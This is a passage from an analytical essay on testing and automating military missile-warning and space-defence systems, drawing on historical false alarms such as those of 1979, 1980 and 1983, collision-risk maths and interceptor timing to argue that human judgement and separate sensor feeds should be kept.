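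After the fighting, two teams could work from the same archived intelligence to the same deadline, one with Maven and one without, and assessors could grade both target lists without knowing which team used Maven. The archive would have to preserve what planners could see on the day, including out-of-date entries. The department could keep the target lists secret and still publish each team's error rate.

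## Missile warning and space defence

Nuclear warning crews kept a count of false alarms, which Maven's users lack. The United States detects missile launches with infrared satellites, then tracks the missiles with radar. When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts conferred. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Officers moved up to the next level, a threat assessment conference, four times and never reached the third level, which brings in the president.

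None of these alarms was a real attack. The crews correctly rejected a long series of them, but an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have done equally well. The record therefore cannot show whether the crews would have recognised an attack.

Two of the four threat assessments had outside causes. In one, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. In the other, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and at first it looked as if one might hit the United States. The other two false alarms started in the warning system's computers.

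### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern was convincing because it came from a test scenario. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the test data had accidentally entered the live computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings.

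Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The screens showed incoming missiles, but six minutes later satellites had still not confirmed any, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. A land-based missile would have needed about 30 minutes to arrive, so most of that time was left. Missiles from submarines could have arrived much sooner.

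The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's command post received a warning of submarine-launched missiles.

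Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standard procedure, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

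The fault was in a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. A test of the computers that analysed the sensor data would have found nothing wrong, and NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending.

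Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. As in 1979, work that belonged on a separate test system had disturbed the live one. NORAD later built an off-site test facility for $16 million. It also changed the format of the line-check message and added a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor feeds before the bombers were alerted.

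Historians disagree about which alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980 and puts the reported number of missiles at 2,200. A chip that turned zeros into 2s could have produced that number, which favours the later date but does not prove it.

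Officials also disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's error before anyone took an irreversible step. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter after the 1980 incidents, "I consider the situation to be very serious." GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that a nuclear strike would have required many more decisions after bomber crews started their engines. But the other side might have seen the bombers preparing and started its own preparations.

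The senators also asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. This has never happened, so nobody can answer from experience. Testers could try it in an exercise by sending crews an obvious error and then, while the crews are looking for its cause, simulating a realistic attack.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, four more, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. The missiles would have needed more than 20 minutes to arrive. The officer on duty at the satellite command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. The ground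 radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's other reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which had entered service only the previous December. A military commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. One later analysis suggests that clouds near the American missile fields had reflected sunlight like a mirror.

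Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war somewhat exaggerate the danger. The first alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically, as other false alarms had, and he finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. Under Soviet procedure, leaders could respond to a warning with a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order. They would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents are available, so he can be more certain about the procedure than about what senior officers thought that night.

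Test data had also caused a false warning on the Soviet side. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer sent out a warning of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army's command centre cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile force, and only one obeyed. That is a high catch rate, but the 30 decisions may not have been independent, because an officer who doubted the order could have called another centre.

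In all these cases, people had minutes to think and other evidence to consult, and they could undo their first steps. Policy changes could remove some of that protection. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has explicitly mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data of a missile launch, before anything explodes. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents uncertain, and that the underlying procedure has probably changed little.

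US Space Command has tested a tool that fuses missile-warning and missile-defence data into a single picture, according to Albon (2025), in *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities*. It planned to install an early version in its operations centre, which also uses Maven. A single picture is quicker to read, but it could remove evidence that helps officers notice errors. Officers found the 1980 error because they had two pictures that disagreed.

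A rough model shows how much a shared fault matters. If two sensors raise false alarms independently at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and a fault in the shared display creates a false attack at rate *g*, then

rate of false attacks that appear confirmed ≈ *f*₁*f*₂ + *g*

If two sensors each report a false attack once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both will report one in the same case about once in a million. A display that wrongly shows an attack once in 10,000 cases causes false alarms 100 times as often. Better sensors would barely reduce the total number of false alarms, but a separate feed from each sensor would give operators a way to catch the display's errors.

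### Six tasks in space

Space forces use or plan to use software for tasks with very different deadlines. Some of the times below are rough estimates, because an attacker can choose how quickly to approach.

| Task | Time budget | Likely cost of a false alarm | Can people undo the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataloguing objects | Hours to days | A wrong entry | Yes, after new observations |
| Detecting manoeuvres | Hours to days | Analysts' time | Yes |
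| Predicting collisions | Up to seven days | Fuel and interrupted service | Mostly, but the fuel is gone |
| Classifying launches | Minutes | Forces on alert | Yes, if they only prepare |
| Defending a satellite | Minutes to days | A needless move, or an attack on a harmless satellite | Moves yes, attacks usually no |
| Intercepting a missile soon after launch | Under a minute to fire | A shot at a peaceful rocket | No, after a hit |

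For the first three tasks, later observations reveal many of the errors. If software predicts where a satellite will be tomorrow, testers can measure the error with tomorrow's radar data. They can therefore replay years of archived observations and score each prediction without staging any events. They cannot do this for an attack on a satellite, because they have few if any real attacks to replay.

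#### Predicting a collision

Operators need the probability that two objects will hit each other, and it depends on how precisely they know the orbits. Let *R* be the combined radius of the two objects, *d* the predicted distance between them at closest approach, and *σ* the uncertainty in their relative position. If *R* is small and the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the path,

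P(collision) ≈ (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Take *R* = 10 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres that stays the same while tracking improves:

| Uncertainty in position | Calculated chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 1 in 20,000 |
| 200 metres | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50 metres | 1 in 150,000 |

The risk first rises about fifteenfold, then falls to less than a hundredth of its peak, although the predicted miss distance does not change. An operator who moves the satellite whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 would plan a manoeuvre at the second reading and cancel it at the third.

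A machine-learning model can try to predict the final estimate of a satellite's collision risk from earlier estimates. Testers should compare it with the simplest forecast, which repeats the latest estimate. That forecast becomes harder to beat as the deadline approaches, because fewer new observations remain to change the result. A model can therefore help most several days ahead, when operators can still wait. Because dangerous encounters are rare, testers also need to report the model's recall, the share of those encounters it identifies, as well as its average score.

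Testers of satellite collision warnings usually compare one calculation with another. When the final estimated risk is 1 in 1,000, there is normally no collision, but that outcome does not show whether the estimate was right. To check it, testers would have to collect thousands of similar cases or test the orbit predictions used to calculate it.

Software cannot fully make up for poor tracking. In 1981 NORAD was tracking more than 4,000 objects, most with less accurate algorithms than it had planned to use, because its standard-issue computers could not handle the better ones. Even a better risk model would have had to rely on the resulting imprecise orbits.

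A satellite needs less fuel to avoid a collision if it manoeuvres early. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second along a low orbit shifts its position by about 2.6 kilometres after a day, but by only about six metres after ten minutes. Operators therefore have good reason to automate the sorting of warnings, so that people see the serious ones while a small change in speed is still enough. The software must also check that the new path does not lead towards another object.

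#### Defending a satellite

If a missile is climbing towards a satellite, the operator may get only ten minutes' warning. A push of one metre per second, 100 times as strong as the one above, would move the satellite about 600 metres in that time, and a missile with its own seeker could follow it. A larger automatic move might help, and a false alarm would mostly waste fuel and interrupt service.

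When one satellite approaches another, the target's owner can have days to decide what to do, but the approaching satellite's purpose is harder to judge. It may be inspecting, eavesdropping or preparing to attack, and its approach could be the same in each case. A classifier could not then tell these cases apart, just as it could not distinguish a friendly jet from a missile that produces the same readings. It can flag the approach early, which leaves people time to ask the approaching satellite's owner, look with another sensor or move the target away.

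### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would include interceptors in orbit. Emil Michael, the US defense under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that such an interceptor could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys and multiple munitions. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reports that he gave this as one reason to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

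An interceptor must cover the distance to the missile within those 90 seconds, so

latest firing time = 90 seconds − distance ÷ average interceptor speed

The American Physical Society abstract on Golden Dome estimates that space-based interceptors would usually need 30 seconds or more to identify their target. Suppose identification takes exactly 30 seconds, the interceptor averages 6 kilometres per second, and its satellite orbits 250 kilometres above the interception altitude. The speed and height are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the Earth's curvature and gravity.

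If the satellite is directly above the missile, the best position, the interceptor needs about 42 seconds to reach it and must leave by second 48. That gives a person at most 18 seconds. If the missile is 259 kilometres to one side, the interceptor needs the full 60 seconds and must leave as soon as the software has identified the target.

Time for approval therefore shrinks the area that each satellite can cover:

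| Time for human approval | Radius each satellite can cover | Satellites needed, compared with no approval time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 259 km | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 215 km | 1.4 times as many |
| 10 seconds | 166 km | 2.4 times as many |
| 15 seconds | 102 km | 6.5 times as many |
| 18 seconds or slightly more | Almost none | Impractically many |

A faster interceptor or a lower orbit would leave more time, and slower detection would leave less. Global Zero estimated that existing US satellites take about one minute to detect a Russian launch. With that delay, the interceptor in this example could travel only 180 kilometres before the deadline and could not reach a missile directly below it.

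Much of the pressure comes from the 90-second target. Lamb estimated that the boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts two to five minutes. If the interceptor had 180 seconds and everything else in the example stayed the same, allowing 30 seconds for approval would require only about 1.6 times as many satellites. But taking that long to intercept would give a fast-burning missile time to release its decoys.

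Designers could also let a person call off the interceptor in flight. In the example the flight lasts between 42 and 60 seconds, so a person would have longer to abort than to approve. This would require a reliable link to an interceptor that can safely miss. It would also move the person from in the loop, approving each launch, to on the loop, able only to abort it. That person would have less than a minute to find contrary evidence, whereas officers needed minutes to recognise that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false.

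Commanders could instead make the decision beforehand by switching the interceptors to automatic only in a crisis and only over certain launch areas. That would protect most peaceful rockets in quiet years. But in a crisis, the software could not rely on one of Petrov's best arguments, that an attack without rising tensions beforehand was unlikely.

The old conference record shows that sensors reported 147 possible threats to North America in 18 months, none of them an attack. Software that automatically fired at 1% of them would have fired once or twice at something harmless. Modern sensors should be better at telling such events apart, but an opponent could launch rockets that look like missiles to draw fire. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is happening from the job of responding to it, and an automatic interceptor would combine the two.

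### What interception tests leave out

The ground-based interceptors that defend the US homeland have more time, because they intercept a warhead during its 20 to 30 minutes in space. But they have had few intercept tests. Even if all 19 attempts on the Missile Defense Agency's 2021 list had hit, they would establish a reliability of only at least about 85%, at 95% confidence.

Firing several interceptors at one warhead should raise the odds of stopping it. If each had an even chance of hitting and their failures were independent, four would stop the warhead about 94% of the time. But a decoy that fools the seeker on one interceptor will probably fool the identical seekers on the other three.

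Interception tests are also scripted. Testers choose the target, prepare the range and know roughly when the launch will come. This is sensible when a single test is expensive and a stray missile could kill someone, and the tests provide good evidence that an interceptor can hit a known kind of target. They provide little evidence about the decision to fire, because everyone involved knows that the target is real. The warning record consists entirely of false alarms, so neither source shows how well a crew or a program separates real attacks from false ones.

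DOT&E wants simulations to fill the gaps that live tests leave. Testers can check a simulated motor or seeker against measurements, but they have to guess an enemy's plan.

Space is a difficult place to test for several other reasons. Outsiders may never learn why a satellite changed its orbit, so they cannot be sure that an example labelled "threatening" was a threat. Destroying a real satellite leaves debris that can damage others for years, which rules out frequent live-fire tests. Secrecy keeps some of the best sensor data from the companies that build the software and from researchers who might find its faults. Testers therefore depend on simulators, often with an opponent that their own side designed.

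#### An AI opponent

The Space Force is trying to make that opponent less predictable. Oxford (2026) reports in *Slingshot to embed AI agent in US Space Force space warfare training* that Slingshot Aerospace won a $27 million contract to build its TALOS agent into the service's training system over 18 months. TALOS uses behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recorded situations to copy what the satellite or its operator did next. The company says TALOS gives trainees an opponent that adapts during an exercise instead of following a script.

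A model that imitates recorded behaviour could be useful, because crews who always face the same script may learn it. But the model can copy only the kinds of behaviour in its recordings, and those presumably come mostly from peacetime, so it may imitate an inspection well but a surprise attack poorly. Small mistakes can also lead it into situations that no recording covers.

The Space Force's training command has tried TALOS, but Oxford's article, which relies on the company's account, gives no measurements. The service could keep some real manoeuvres out of the training data and test how well the agent predicts them. It could also train one group against TALOS and another against scripted opponents, then have both face a skilled human opponent. It should avoid using the same recordings to build the opponent and the aid that detects its manoeuvres, because the aid would then perform better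 in the simulator than against a real enemy.

### The Space Force's three tiers

In March 2026 the Space Force's acquisition arm described a framework that divides AI tools into three tiers (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*). Enterprise tools, such as general-purpose language models, serve the whole department. Functional tools are adapted to a profession such as acquisition or testing. Mission-specific tools include software that analyses launch activity and software that helps missile-warning operators identify the threats they are tracking.

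The tiers group tools by how specialised they are, which helps the service decide what to buy and what to build. They are less useful for deciding how much testing a tool needs. A tool for studying last month's launches belongs to the same tier as a missile warning tool, but an error in the first may waste an analyst's afternoon, while an error in the second could put nuclear forces on alert.

Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, says the framework puts accurate decisions ahead of AI adoption. In his view, AI improves a decision if it speeds up the response, reduces mental effort or raises confidence in the data. The false alarms are evidence that raising confidence does not improve decisions, at least when the data are wrong. Petrov judged correctly partly because he had little confidence in his system, and a tool that raised his confidence without fixing the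 software would have made a mistake more likely. Faster responses have a similar weakness, since the officers in 1979 needed the six minutes in which no confirmation came.

Such tools may soon inform decisions to use weapons in orbit. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced "on-orbit space control weapons" at a conference in September 2026, according to U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). The department uses "space control" for both offensive and defensive capabilities, so it is unclear from the term whether the weapons are meant to protect American satellites or attack others. Meink also said the threat was changing faster than he had thought possible 18 months earlier. Such rapid change would worsen the existing shortage of up-to-date test threats.

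### Which tasks to automate

The case for automation is strongest in cataloguing objects, flagging manoeuvres and sorting collision warnings. This is because there are far too many objects to track by hand, testers can score the software against later observations, and operators usually have time to correct a mistake. Small avoidance manoeuvres are a reasonable next step if the software checks the new path and people can cancel them. Guardians could use the time saved on the few approaches that need judgement. The Air Force's MASH trial has already given some of them practice with such tools.

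In missile warning, software has to detect launches, because no person could watch the raw infrared data from every satellite. It can also trigger reversible steps to protect forces, although even these carry some risk in a crisis. The evidence does not support letting it conclude that an attack is under way. Crews caught the known false alarms by comparing separate sources and asking whether an attack made sense, and any new aid should leave them the sources and time to do this.

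Automatic attacks on other satellites are the hardest to justify, since an approaching satellite often leaves the target's owner time to ask questions and move the target. The case for automatic firing is stronger for interceptors in orbit, because waiting for a person may mean missing a nuclear missile. But neither the interception tests nor the warning record shows that software can tell an attack from a harmless launch reliably enough to fire without human approval. A government that requires such approval would have to let the missile burn for longer than 90 seconds or pay for many more satellites.
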